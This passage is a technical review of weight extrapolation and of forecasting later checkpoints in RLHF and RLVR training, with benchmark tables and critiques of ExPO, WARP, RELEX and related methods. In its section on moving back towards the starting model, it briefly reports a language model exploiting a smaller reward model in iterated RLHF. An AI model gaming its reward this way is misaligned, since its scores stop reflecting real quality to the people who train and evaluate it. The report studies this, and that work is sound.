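Extrapolating from the first model through the second strengthens what the second learned but subtracts part of what the first learned, including anything useful. To first order, the gain is α times the difference between their scores, so it is small if the models score about the same.

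Sibling checkpoints may also be far apart. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Google's Gemma 7B from the same starting point, changing only the order of the prompts. The copies' weight changes were nearly at right angles to each other. If two weight changes a and b have equal length and meet at a right angle, b − a is about 1.4 times as long as either. Extrapolating between such siblings therefore means moving the weights a long way for a small expected gain. This is less of a problem when siblings differ by one deliberate change, as with the two coding models that Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained under different rewards.

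OpenChat 3.5 is the SFT checkpoint of Starling 7B alpha, and OpenChat 3.5-0106 is the SFT checkpoint of Starling 7B beta. Extrapolating from each OpenChat model through its own RLHF descendant raised the AlpacaEval score, but extrapolating from one OpenChat model through the other did not help. In the successful pairs, the second model was descended from the first and had preference training, so either factor could explain the difference.

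Extrapolation can also fail when one checkpoint is a direct descendant of the other. In the 2025 version, Zheng and colleagues report that Storm-7B, a chat model trained with several rounds of DPO and a length penalty, collapsed at α = 0.1, the smallest value in their usual search. Repeated DPO alone can't explain the collapse, since Snorkel 7B and the iterative Llama 3 8B both improved at α = 0.3.

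Storm-7B having already reached its best score would not fully explain the failure either. Just past a smooth peak, the score should fall only slightly, and the model should still write normal text. The weight difference Δθ may have been unusually large, or the region of working models may end abruptly just past Storm-7B's final weights. A wrong starting checkpoint would also produce this kind of failure. Measuring the norm of Δθ and testing blends of the two models would help distinguish these explanations.

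### Extrapolating from a pretrained model

*Extrapolation Merging* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from extrapolating from pretrained models through SFT checkpoints, in contrast to the failure described above. The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4. They chose the two best checkpoints for each model and extrapolated from the pretrained model through each one, with α from 0.1 to 0.5. Seven of the eight checkpoints improved their average score across five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

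They then merged each pair of extrapolated models by taking a weighted average, and called the whole procedure ExMe. If w is the weight on the first model, the result is

θ_base + w(1 + α₁)Δ₁ + (1 − w)(1 + α₂)Δ₂,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from the pretrained model to the two SFT checkpoints. This is still extrapolation, but along a blend of two directions. Averaging could cancel some of the noise peculiar to each checkpoint while keeping the change they share.

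| Pretrained model | Best SFT model | SFT models merged | Best extrapolated model | Extrapolated models merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68.10 | 68.23 | 70.92 | 71.33 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 69.61 | 69.67 | 71.76 | 72.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.60 | 42.02 | 42.20 | 42.83 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 48.58 | 48.53 | 48.79 | 49.09 |

For the Qwen models, most of the improvement came from extrapolation, and merging added only 0.3 to 0.7 points. That extra gain could come from picking the best of many candidates, because Lin and colleagues tried five values of α for each checkpoint and nine merging weights for each pair, then reported scores on the same benchmarks they had used to choose between them. The paper's formula and a figure caption are inconsistent about which model the merging weight applies to, so anyone repeating the work will have to settle that. Judging by its scores, the merged Qwen2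 7B model seems to consist mostly of the better extrapolated model.

The effect varied between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning raised one Qwen2 7B checkpoint's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 22.3% to 41.6%, and extrapolation with α = 0.5 raised it to 58.3%. That one benchmark accounts for the whole rise in the checkpoint's average. On CMMLU, a test of knowledge in Chinese, fine-tuning lowered the score from 83.1% to 80.7%, and extrapolation lowered it further, to 79.9%. Since the training data was general conversation, the large gain on GSM8K may come more from giving answers in the expected form than from better mathematics.

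Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the pretrained model on one coding test, and extrapolation raised its score by up to 2.4 points. On another coding test and on GSM8K, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the pretrained model, and extrapolation lowered its scores further at every strength they tried. So extrapolating from the same pair of checkpoints can help on one task and hurt on another.

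Zheng and colleagues argue that extrapolating from their pretrained and SFT checkpoints failed because fine-tuning does not directly aim at a higher preference score. Lin and colleagues measured task accuracy instead and gained most where fine-tuning had already helped, which helps to explain the conflicting results. The two groups also used different models and training data. Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples may have moved the weights much less than Mistral's Instruct training did, which would leave more room to extrapolate.

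### Moving back towards the starting model

Some researchers recommend going in the opposite direction, from the trained model back towards its starting point. Ramé and colleagues made this the last step of WARP, a method for RLHF that Google DeepMind published two months after ExPO. Each round of WARP has three steps:

1. Train two or more copies of the model with reinforcement learning. The KL penalty holds each copy near a moving average of its own recent weights, which gives it more freedom than a fixed reference.
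2. Merge the copies with a spherical average, which preserves the length of their weight changes. An ordinary average of two changes at right angles would be about 30% shorter than either.
3. Move from the merged model back towards the start of the round, usually keeping only 30% of the change.

In this report's notation, the last step has s = 0.3, or α = −0.7. The resulting model is the starting point for the next round.

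The third step worked in these experiments because reward rose quickly at first along the line and then flattened, while the KL divergence from the starting model grew almost in proportion to the distance. If reward follows a parabola that peaks at the trained model, a model that keeps 30% of the weight change keeps 51% of the gain in reward, with only about 30% of the KL divergence. Ramé and colleagues also found that these blends had higher reward than checkpoints from the training run at the same KL divergence.

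The WARP researchers care about KL divergence because they trust their reward model only near the SFT checkpoint. Evaluations against other models give some independent support. The model's results against Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, improved over the first three rounds of WARP and then stopped improving. That comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the third step contributed.

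ExPO and WARP are compatible if the best position depends on how far training has already gone. Suppose the score along a direction is highest at a distance d* from the start, and training stops at a distance d. The best extrapolation ratio is then

s* = d*/d.

A run that stops early has s* above 1 and should go further, while one that has gone too far has s* below 1 and should move back.

The DPO runs of Zheng and colleagues roughly fit this picture. At 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of training, their best α values correspond to ratios of 9, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.3. If d* were the same for every run and distance grew in proportion to training steps, the ratio would fall from 9 to 4.5, 2.25 and 0.9. The ratio falls as training gets longer, though the full run still gained from going slightly further. A close match would be surprising, because weights rarely move at a constant rate and each run has its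 own direction.

WARP shows a similar trend. In runs of up to 9,000 steps, Ramé and colleagues found that after longer training, they got a better result at low KL divergence by keeping a smaller part of the change. But the length of training explains only part of the disagreement. WARP's fully trained model still had a higher reward than the blends between it and the starting model, and Ramé and colleagues moved back toward the start because they also counted distance from it against a model. ExPO's search for α ignores that distance, so it would choose a larger step from the same two checkpoints.

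They also tried ratios up to 2, which is extrapolation with α up to 1. This partly made up for the shortening that ordinary averaging causes, but spherical averages still gave more reward at high KL divergence. When extrapolating from a model made by averaging, some of the benefit may therefore come from restoring the lost length.

Newer work keeps the idea of moving back but often applies it during training. *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) makes several quick updates, then interpolates back before continuing. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 45.4 after 200 steps, compared with 40.6 when a KL penalty replaced the interpolation. When the number of quick updates rose from three to seven, the version with the KL penalty collapsed after step 80, while the interpolated one reached 46.1. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization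 in RLHF* (2026) forms a training target by blending the current and starting models' output probabilities, not their weights, and obtains more reward for the same KL divergence. Researchers also still interpolate between finished models. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies blends of ordinary chat models with models trained to reason at length.

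Moving the weights part of the way back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't reliably undo bad training, however. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, training a new reward model in each round. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement, so they could see when the language model was exploiting the smaller one. Restarting every round from the SFT checkpoint was robust but limited how far the model could improve. Models that continued from the latest checkpoint, or from a blend of it with an earlier one, often failed to recover from exploitation in an early round. Blending only shrinks the bad change, and extrapolating would amplify it.

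### Checklist for choosing a pair

- **Check the family relationship.** The later model should have started its training from the earlier one. A shared name or architecture does not establish this.
- **Keep early checkpoints.** Save several from the first half of the run and extrapolate from more than one. Their own scores don't predict which will extrapolate best.
- **Look for bias in the training data.** Compare the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, then the answer lengths of the two models. If length has already jumped, expect little from extrapolation.
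- **Compare the two models task by task.** Extrapolation will probably magnify any loss between them, including losses in honesty or safety that a preference score would miss.
- **Score some blends first.** Try s = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The score should rise steadily all the way to the later model. If it peaks earlier, move back instead.
- **Start with a very small step.** Try α = 0.05 before 0.1 and read some of the answers. Storm-7B would have failed this test or come close.
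- **Decide what distance costs.** If the reward model is reliable only near the SFT checkpoint, set a limit on KL divergence before searching for α.

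## Predicting later checkpoints from the start of a reinforcement learning run

ExPO uses two checkpoints, but developers can save hundreds during a training run. They can use these to estimate how each weight is changing and project the trend to a later step. Researchers have mostly tried this with RLVR, where long runs require a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues report that each of their training runs took about 2,000 GPU hours.

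The simplest method takes one weight, plots its value at each checkpoint against the training step, and fits the straight line with the smallest squared errors. A number called R² measures the fit:

R² = 1 − (squared errors around the line) / (squared deviations from the average).

An R² of 1 means every point is on the line, and 0 means the line does no better than the weight's average value. If we fit the line to early checkpoints and test it on later ones, R² can be negative, because the line can predict the weight's later values less accurately than their average would.

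### How straight the paths are

Wang and colleagues fitted lines to the weights in 13 training runs, leaving out weights that never changed. Twelve were RLVR runs on Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, using three algorithms. Each had a median R² between 0.73 and 0.87. The thirteenth was an SFT run, with a median R² of 0.43.

However, the SFT run is a poor comparison because it trained a different model on school mathematics problems, with a learning rate a thousand times higher than in most of the RLVR runs. Any of these differences could explain its lower R².

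A random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction, is a better baseline. If a single weight moves this way, with no trend, a line fitted to its path still has an average R² of about 0.44, however long the walk. The SFT median is close to that value, but the RLVR medians are well above it, so most weights in the RLVR runs probably did have a trend.

The models' outputs also changed steadily. Wang and colleagues used every checkpoint to score the same set of solutions, written by the starting model, and tracked the log-probability of each token. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84. Words such as "wait" and "but", which often come before a correction, became steadily more likely, while the probabilities of many tokens inside calculations hardly changed.

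The steady change in outputs is surprising because a network multiplies changing quantities together, which adds a term in t², where t is the number of training steps. In the layer that Wang and colleagues examined, that term was tiny compared with the linear one. But forecasting 6.7 times as far into training makes the t² term 6.7 times as large relative to the linear term, so outputs that change steadily during the observed steps may not keep doing so.

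### Why training might follow a line

Wang and colleagues tested three possible explanations and rejected them:

- **Small updates.** RLVR usually has a low learning rate, and almost any curve looks straight over a short distance. But weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold also left the median at 0.84.
- **The optimizer.** AdamW, the usual optimizer, averages recent gradients, which could smooth the path. Plain gradient descent without that averaging gave a median of 0.81.
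- **Earlier fine-tuning.** SFT before reinforcement learning might leave the model in an unusually flat region. A run that started from a base model without SFT had a median of 0.87.

The higher learning rate also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, from 42% to 32%. A high R² therefore does not show that training is going well, because a run can follow a straight path to a worse model.

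Their preferred explanation is noise in the training signal. RLVR credits whole answers, so it rewards mistakes in right answers and punishes correct steps in wrong ones. Over many answers these errors mostly cancel, leaving a push towards patterns common in successful answers. The noise hides rare or subtle patterns, so the average direction of the updates changes little.

To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the training signal for some tokens, so that the model learned to make those tokens less likely. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58. When they instead reversed the signal for whole sequences and cut those sequences off at random points, the median was 0.57. With still more noise, R² fell.

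So noise can make a path straighter, but the noisy SFT runs were still well below the lowest RLVR median. The test also slowed learning, because reversing the signal on a share q of tokens multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2q. A model that has learned less may follow a straighter path for that reason alone.

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about GRPO. Let v_R be the average direction that makes the starting model's own correct answers more likely, and let p be the share of answers that are currently correct. Near the start of training, the average GRPO gradient is approximately

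√(p/(1 − p)) · v_R.

The direction v_R is fixed, and only its multiplier changes, from 0.5 when 20% of answers are right to 2 when 80% are. The model should therefore keep moving in the same direction, though not necessarily at a constant speed.

The theorem assumes that the model stays near its starting weights, where the gradient of each answer's log-probability barely changes. The approximation error grows with distance from those weights. This assumption is in tension with the claim that small updates do not cause the linearity. The proof does not involve noise either, and under the same assumption SFT would also have an almost constant gradient.

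How far the weights move may explain much of the contrast with SFT. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT changed the weights about a thousand times as much as reinforcement learning did. SFT's tenfold higher learning rate is not enough to explain a difference that large. An SFT run that moved the weights as little as an RLVR run would be a fairer test.

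### AlphaRL and the strongest direction

Cai and colleagues analyzed the change in each weight matrix using singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Keeping only the largest pattern gives a rank-1 approximation, which takes far fewer numbers to store than the full matrix.

Researchers took the total weight change from a finished run and kept only the largest pattern in each matrix. This pattern had only 19% of the full change's norm, so they enlarged it about fivefold to match that norm before adding it to the base model. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the result matched the fully trained model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The much-amplified pattern was therefore enough for these problems, but the experiment doesn't show that the rest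 of the change was negligible.

The forecasting method AlphaRL computes a new rank-1 approximation at every early checkpoint. It fits these approximations against the checkpoints' accuracy on MATH-500 rather than the training step, then solves for the approximation that should go with a chosen target accuracy.

A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 46.3% on six benchmarks after 40% of a DAPO run. AlphaRL raised this to 53.3%, almost the same as the full run's 53.4%. With two other algorithms, it came within 2.3 points of the full run. Starting from 10% of training, it roughly matched ordinary training at 40% with DAPO, and scored two to three points lower than that with the other two algorithms.

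Cai and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play a simple form of poker against itself. At 40% of training, AlphaRL raised the model's win rate against another language model from 43% to 59%, compared with 65% after the full run. This suggests the method is not limited to mathematics.

Cai and colleagues define relative accuracy as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy and set the target to 1. But a developer who stops early would have to guess what accuracy the full run would have reached. Cai and colleagues also used MATH-500 both to fit the forecast and as one of the six test benchmarks.

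### RELEX step by step

RELEX, the method of Wei and colleagues, fits its forecast to the training step, so it needs no accuracy scores. It treats each weight tensor (usually one matrix in one layer) separately:

1. Save a checkpoint at every step of a short observation window, and subtract the base model's weights from each.
2. Write each difference as one long row of numbers, and stack the rows in order of time.
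3. Use SVD to find the single direction v that accounts for most of the changes in the stack.
4. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along v. This gives one coefficient c per checkpoint.
5. Fit a line to the coefficients, c(t) = at + b, and read off its value at the target step.
6. Multiply v by that value and add the result to the base weights.

RELEX uses the same direction v for the whole window, whereas AlphaRL's pattern can rotate from one checkpoint to the next. Because v covers the entire tensor, the predicted change doesn't have to be a rank-1 matrix.

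Suppose a tensor has only two weights and we save it at steps 25, 50 and 75. In millionths, its changes from the base model are (4.2, 4.4), (6.6, 6.2) and (12.6, 8.2). The strongest direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the coefficients along it are 6, 9 and 15. The best-fitting line through these coefficients is c(t) = 0.18t + 1, where t is the step, with an R² of 0.96. At step 500 the line gives a coefficient of 91, so the predicted change is 91 × (0.8, 0.6) = (72.8, 54.6).

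Fitting a separate line to each weight would give (83.4, 40.5). The difference comes from small movements at right angles to the main direction. These were never larger than 1 across the three checkpoints, but extending their trend to step 500 produces a shift of almost 18, which could be an error or a real change. RELEX discards these movements on the assumption that they are noise.

The calculation takes little compute, but saving every checkpoint requires storage. A hundred copies of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision take up about 1.6 terabytes.

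### How the predicted models scored

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a collection of competition problems. RELEX used the first 75 steps (15% of training) for the two smaller models and the first 100 (20%) for the largest. The table lists accuracy on MATH first, then the average on five other sets of competition problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
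|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2 / 13.3 | 64.0 / 18.6 | 73.9 / 22.1 |
| Full training | 71.5 / 19.8 | 85.5 / 33.7 | 88.5 / 38.8 |
| ExPO | 67.7 / 19.1 | 82.7 / 31.3 | 85.5 / 32.9 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 / 18.1 | 80.7 / 27.8 | 85.0 / 32.9 |
| Line through two checkpoints | 70.4 / 19.9 | 82.8 / 31.7 | 87.2 / 35.0 |
| RELEX | 71.6 / 21.7 | 85.6 / 34.4 | 87.4 / 38.0 |

RELEX matched full training on MATH for the two smaller models and came within about a point for the largest. On the other problems, it did slightly better than full training for the smaller models and slightly worse for the largest. Some of those problem sets are very small. On AIME 2025, for example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 21 of 240 answers right (8.8%) with RELEX and 11 (4.6%) with full training.

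The choice of window probably makes RELEX look slightly better than it is. Wei and colleagues tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps, and their main comparison uses whichever gave each model the best MATH score at step 500. For the smallest model, scores ranged from 70.4% to 71.6% across the four windows. With another window, RELEX would still have come close to full training but would not have beaten it.

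ExPO may also perform better than the table suggests. Wei and colleagues describe it as using a fixed extrapolation strength α, but the original procedure searches for the best α. If the line through two checkpoints starts at the base model, it has the same formula as ExPO, so the gap between the two methods' rows would come entirely from the difference in α.

Much of the improvement had also already happened during the observation window. With a 75-step window, the predicted step-100 models, only 25 steps past the last checkpoint, had 84%, 73% and 67% of the full run's gain on MATH, from the smallest model to the largest. Extrapolating further to step 500 therefore had to add only the remaining 16% to 33%. The comparison table doesn't include the unmodified checkpoint at the end of the window, whose score would show how much extrapolation added.

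### Whether the path bends

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the straight line with more flexible curves. On the smallest model, with a 75-step window, the MATH scores were:

| Curve fitted to the coefficients | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 67.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Cubic polynomial | 66.9 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
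| Neural network | 67.2 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.1 |

The cubic curve had collapsed by step 300. Its t³ term grows about 300-fold between steps 75 and 500, which greatly magnifies even a slight bend from noise in the window. The neural network did about as well as the line and was half a point better at step 500. Wei and colleagues preferred the line because it was simpler and the network had no consistent advantage.

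Chen, Qian and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026). They fitted lines to the rank-1 changes at ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. R² on those five was below zero for more than half of the parameter updates.

This is a proper forecasting test, but R² penalizes small errors heavily over such a short stretch. Suppose the true values at the next five checkpoints are 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, and a line predicts 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17. The slope is right and each value is off by less than a fifth, yet R² is −1. A forecast with a negative R² is inaccurate, but a model built from it might still perform well.

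The two groups also measured different things. Chen and colleagues recomputed the rank-1 pattern at different checkpoints, so it could rotate, while Wei and colleagues measured progress along one fixed direction. Both findings could be correct, because progress along a fixed direction can be steady even while the recomputed pattern rotates.

Chen and colleagues built a nonlinear method, NExt, on that result. NExt first trains the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. After 150 steps, it trains a small neural network on the saved checkpoints to predict how the rank-1 changes develop over 50 steps. It then multiplies the next predicted change by 1.5, adds it to the model, and trains the model for another 100 steps.

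| | RELEX | NExt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | full weight tensors | LoRA matrices |
| Direction of change | one for the whole window | recomputed for each difference |
| Forecast | straight line | neural network |
| Steps before the jump | 75 or 100 | 150 |
| Length of the jump | 400 steps or more | a 50-step prediction, enlarged 1.5 times |
| Steps after the jump | none | 100 |
| Compared with | 500 steps | 400 steps |

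On four Qwen2.5 models, NExt scored slightly higher after 250 steps than ordinary training did after 400. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.2% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 24.0% for full-parameter training and 23.5% for LoRA. AlphaRL scored 21.6% with 250 steps, lower than the 23.1% from ordinary full-parameter training with the same number of steps.

It is hard to tell how much of NExt's advantage comes from the curve, because ordinary training after the jump also repairs some errors. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 18.8% right after the jump and 21.6% after 100 more steps. LoRA also mattered, since without it the 3-billion-parameter model ended at 28.7%, below the 29.5% that ordinary full-parameter training reached in 250 steps. Chen and colleagues found that LoRA concentrates more of the weight change in the strongest pattern, so a rank-1 forecast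 misses less of it.

The NExt results do not establish that a curve works better than a straight line, because they don't include a straight-line forecast on the same LoRA checkpoints followed by the same 100 steps of training. RELEX's success does not show which is better either, since its neural network did equally well and Wei and colleagues tested it on only one model.

### The random-walk objection

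Wei and colleagues found that the coefficient along the strongest direction fit a line with an R² above 0.98 for most tensors. A process with no preferred direction can produce almost the same result, so the fit is weaker evidence of an orderly path than it seems.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed random walks in spaces with many more dimensions than steps. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average position and then finds the directions of greatest variation by SVD. About 60% of the variation is along the first direction and 80% along the first two. The walk's position along the first direction follows half of a cosine wave, from peak to trough, and a straight line fits that curve with an R² of about 0.986.

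This happens because each checkpoint on a walk includes all the earlier steps, so neighbouring checkpoints are close together and the first and last are far apart. PCA picks a direction that separates early checkpoints from late ones, and progress along it is bound to look smooth.

RELEX measures change from the base model and doesn't subtract the average, which alters the figures slightly. For a random walk with no drift, meaning no consistent push in one direction, the first direction then accounts for 81% of the variation, and a straight line fits its coefficient with an R² of 0.96. If the window is T steps long, the cosine similarity between the predicted and real changes at a later step t should be about 0.90√(T/t). For T = 75, the similarity is 0.78 at step 100 and 0.35 at step 500.

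Wei and colleagues compared the real and predicted weights of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, so we can check their measurements against a random walk and against steady motion in a straight line:

| Measurement | Trained model | Walk without drift | Steady straight motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction's share of the top five (one tensor) | 81% | 84% | 100% |
| R² of its coefficient | above 0.98 for most tensors | 0.96 | 1 |
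| Cosine of predicted and real change, steps 100 and 500 | 0.72 and 0.35 | 0.78 and 0.35 | 1 and 1 |
| Size of predicted change relative to real, steps 100 and 500 | 1.26 and 2.70 | 1.17 and 2.47 | 1 and 1 |

RELEX predicted this model's weights about as well as it would have if training had been a random walk with no overall direction.

However, training must have had some direction, because accuracy rose from 48% to over 71% and the predicted model was about as accurate as the trained one. A small drift inside a large random walk would explain both facts. Each step would contain a small useful part, similar from step to step, and a much larger random part spread over more than a billion weights. The random part would dominate any measurement of distance or angle, but its effects on the answers would mostly cancel out.

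Real training from step 75 to step 500 would multiply the useful part by about 6.7 but the random part by only √6.7, or 2.6, because random steps partly cancel out. Extrapolation multiplies both by 6.7. The predicted model would then have the right amount of useful change but too much noise, which fits the oversized weight change in the table. The extra noise would also help explain why accuracy falls if the projection goes far enough.

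This explanation is still a conjecture. Training the same model twice with different random seeds could test it. The useful part should appear in both weight differences, while the random parts should be unrelated. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found a similar pattern in the image classifier ResNet-50, whose training resembled a random walk with a large drift. They also note that in a long enough walk with constant drift, the first principal component is the direction of the drift.

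A high R² is easy to get, so forecasts of steps outside the window are better evidence. RELEX's forecasts of those steps do well on accuracy but poorly on weights. A further control would be to move the model the same distance in a random direction, as Ilharco and colleagues did with their task vectors. If accuracy rose only along the fitted direction, the useful drift would have to lie along that direction.

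### From mathematics to preferences and safety

RLVR on mathematics is an unusually favourable case because the test measures almost the same thing as the training reward. Wang and colleagues do not settle whether training against a reward model, as in RLHF, also follows a straight path.

The run closest to preference training taught a 32-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with checkable requirements. Its median R² was 0.81, about the same as for mathematics. This suggests that linearity doesn't depend on the subject matter, but a program still checked every answer.

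Cai and colleagues did apply their rank-1 test to DPO, although with preferences about steps in mathematical solutions. They measured accuracy on MATH-500 relative to the fully trained model:

| Training method | Average size of the weight change | Relative accuracy with rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 62% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 56% |
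| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% |

The base model could already solve many of the problems, so despite the 62% figure for DPO, the rank-1 version may have kept little or none of the improvement from DPO. A method that keeps only the strongest direction could therefore fail after DPO, even though ExPO, which keeps the whole weight difference, improved most of the DPO models it was tested on.

RLHF might behave more like RLVR, since in both the model learns from answers it has just written. Cai and colleagues think this is one reason reinforcement learning changes the weights in so few directions. But distillation on the model's own answers, guided by a stronger model's predictions, reached only 56%, so learning from fresh answers is not enough by itself.

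A rank-1 forecast has another weakness for safety training, because SVD ranks directions by how much the weights moved, not by how much the change matters. If a model learned to refuse a rare kind of dangerous request through a small change in a few tensors, RELEX could discard that change as noise without lowering any mathematics score. The accuracy results do not rule this out, because the predicted weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model differed so much from the trained ones.

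A direct test would be to record refusals, false statements and sycophancy at every checkpoint of an RLHF run, forecast the final model from the first 15% or 20% of steps, and then finish the run. The forecast would have to match the trained model on each behaviour separately, including the rare ones.

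## Reducing the error by returning to training or extrapolating outputs

RELEX covers hundreds of training steps in a single jump with no correction along the way, so an error in the forecast's direction grows in proportion to the length of the jump. Some researchers take shorter jumps with ordinary training in between, a procedure called re-grounding. Others extrapolate the two checkpoints' token scores instead of their weights.

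### Re-grounding

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Steps are Informative*, the first version of their paper on linear dynamics, alternated m steps of reinforcement learning with a projection over the next n steps. If θ_a is the model at the start of a block of training and θ_b is the model m steps later, the projection is

θ_next = θ_b + (n/m)(θ_b − θ_a).

The extrapolation strength α is therefore n/m. One cycle of the (20, 100) schedule, which has α = 5, goes as follows:

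1. Save the current weights as θ_a.
2. Run 20 ordinary training steps and save the result as θ_b.
3. Add five times the difference to θ_b. The new model stands in for the one that ordinary training would have reached 100 steps later.
4. Start the next 20 steps from the new model. It learns from its own answers, so the weights may now move in a different direction, and the next jump follows only that new direction.

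The first version of the paper writes the rule one step at a time, as θ_{k+1} = θ_{k−1} + β(θ_k − θ_{k−1}). Implemented literally, this would extend only the last training step, which is mostly noise. The revised version instead describes a projection along the direction of all 20 steps, as in the formula above.

Returning to training corrects only errors that lower the reward. If a jump makes the model worse at mathematics, a mathematics reward counteracts this over the next 20 steps, but it does not counteract a greater willingness to state falsehoods. These runs also had no KL penalty.

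Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which they trained on mathematics problems. In the table, each arrow points from the result of ordinary training to the result of re-grounding after the same number of real training steps. The LiveCodeBench column gives the share of coding problems for which at least one of four programs was correct.

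| Real steps | Schedule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | (100, 100) | 31.7% → 33.2% | 25.4% → 29.8% | 84.2% → 86.1% | 27.1% → 26.2% |
| 400 | (300, 600) | 33.9% → 36.7% | 26.8% → 30.1% | 85.3% → 86.6% | 28.1% → 29.1% |
| 800 | (100, 100) | 34.9% → 39.8% | 29.3% → 30.9% | 86.6% → 86.7% | 28.2% → 29.1% |
| 1,200 | (100, 100) | 38.3% → 41.2% | 30.0% → 31.2% | 86.6% → 87.3% | 28.6% → 27.6% |

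All the mathematics scores improved, by up to 4.9 points. Coding improved at two budgets and got worse at the other two, by about a point each time. The first version of the paper nevertheless claims gains on every benchmark. Ordinary training on mathematics hardly improved coding either, so there was little progress to speed up.

### Where the sixfold speedup comes from

The (20, 100) schedule passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100, or 6.1 times as many. This is about the most the schedule could save if projected steps were as good as real ones, because each cycle advances 120 steps using only 20 real ones. Nine full cycles advance 1,080 steps, so the re-grounded model reached 38% at almost the same point as the ordinary run.

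At a target of 40%, the advantage was much smaller. The (100, 100) schedule reached it with 900 real steps. Ordinary training took 1.6 times as many, which implies about 1,440. Nine full cycles of this schedule cover 1,800 steps, half of them projected, so each projected step replaced only about 0.6 of a real one.

The speedup depends so much on the target because ordinary training improves the model slowly and unevenly. Between steps 400 and 800, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose by only one point, so a model that scores one point higher can appear to be hundreds of steps ahead. Interpolating between the ordinary scores in the table suggests that re-grounding was about 1.7 times faster at the 200-step budget and 2.5 times faster at 400. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and even with 64 attempts at each, chance could move a score by around a point.

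The comparison by budget doesn't include the (20, 100) schedule, so the only evidence for the sixfold figure is from AIME 2024. The figure is also a ratio of step counts, though Wang and colleagues call it a wall-clock speedup. A step takes a few minutes early in a run but tens of minutes later, as the model learns to write longer answers, so the saving in hours may differ. Their re-grounding runs took about 700 GPU hours each, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary run.

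When Wang and colleagues tried to move faster simply by raising the learning rate tenfold, accuracy fell by ten points. They attribute the drop to noise. Individual gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the run's main direction, and a higher learning rate amplifies the noise along with the trend, whereas some of the noise cancels over 20 small steps.

Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because twenty steps at six times the learning rate would let the noise cancel equally well and, to a first approximation, end at the same point as a (20, 100) cycle. The difference is probably in the models that produce the gradients. At a high learning rate, each step starts from a model that the previous large step has disturbed, and learns from that model's answers. With re-grounding, all 20 steps stay close to a working model, and the one large move comes at the end. The (100, 100) schedule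 only doubles the distance, so an ordinary run at twice the usual learning rate would be a fairer comparison for it than one at ten times.

### Earlier weight forecasting

The idea of replacing some training steps with predictions is older than language-model reinforcement learning. *Introspection* (2017) describes a small neural network that takes four past values of a weight and predicts a later one. It learned from the weight history of one network, then sped up the training of others by making predictions at a few chosen points, with ordinary training in between. In 2023, Jang and colleagues proposed Weight Nowcaster Networks, which predict near-future weights every few steps, while the Adam optimizer performs the steps in between. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues, 2024) introduced NiNo, which also uses information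 about which neurons connect to each other. NiNo sped up Adam training by up to 50% on vision and language tasks.

Re-grounding keeps this alternation but replaces the learned predictor with linear extrapolation. NExt, by Chen and colleagues, keeps a learned predictor but extrapolates only once. Other methods drop the alternation. *Less is More* (2025) forecasts far ahead, with the aim of avoiding most further training. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) forecasts a run's future score instead of its weights, to decide which of many runs to continue.

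### Extrapolating the outputs

Given the same prompt and partial answer, two checkpoints each produce a logit for every possible next token. If ℓ0 and ℓ1 are their lists of logits, output-level extrapolation uses

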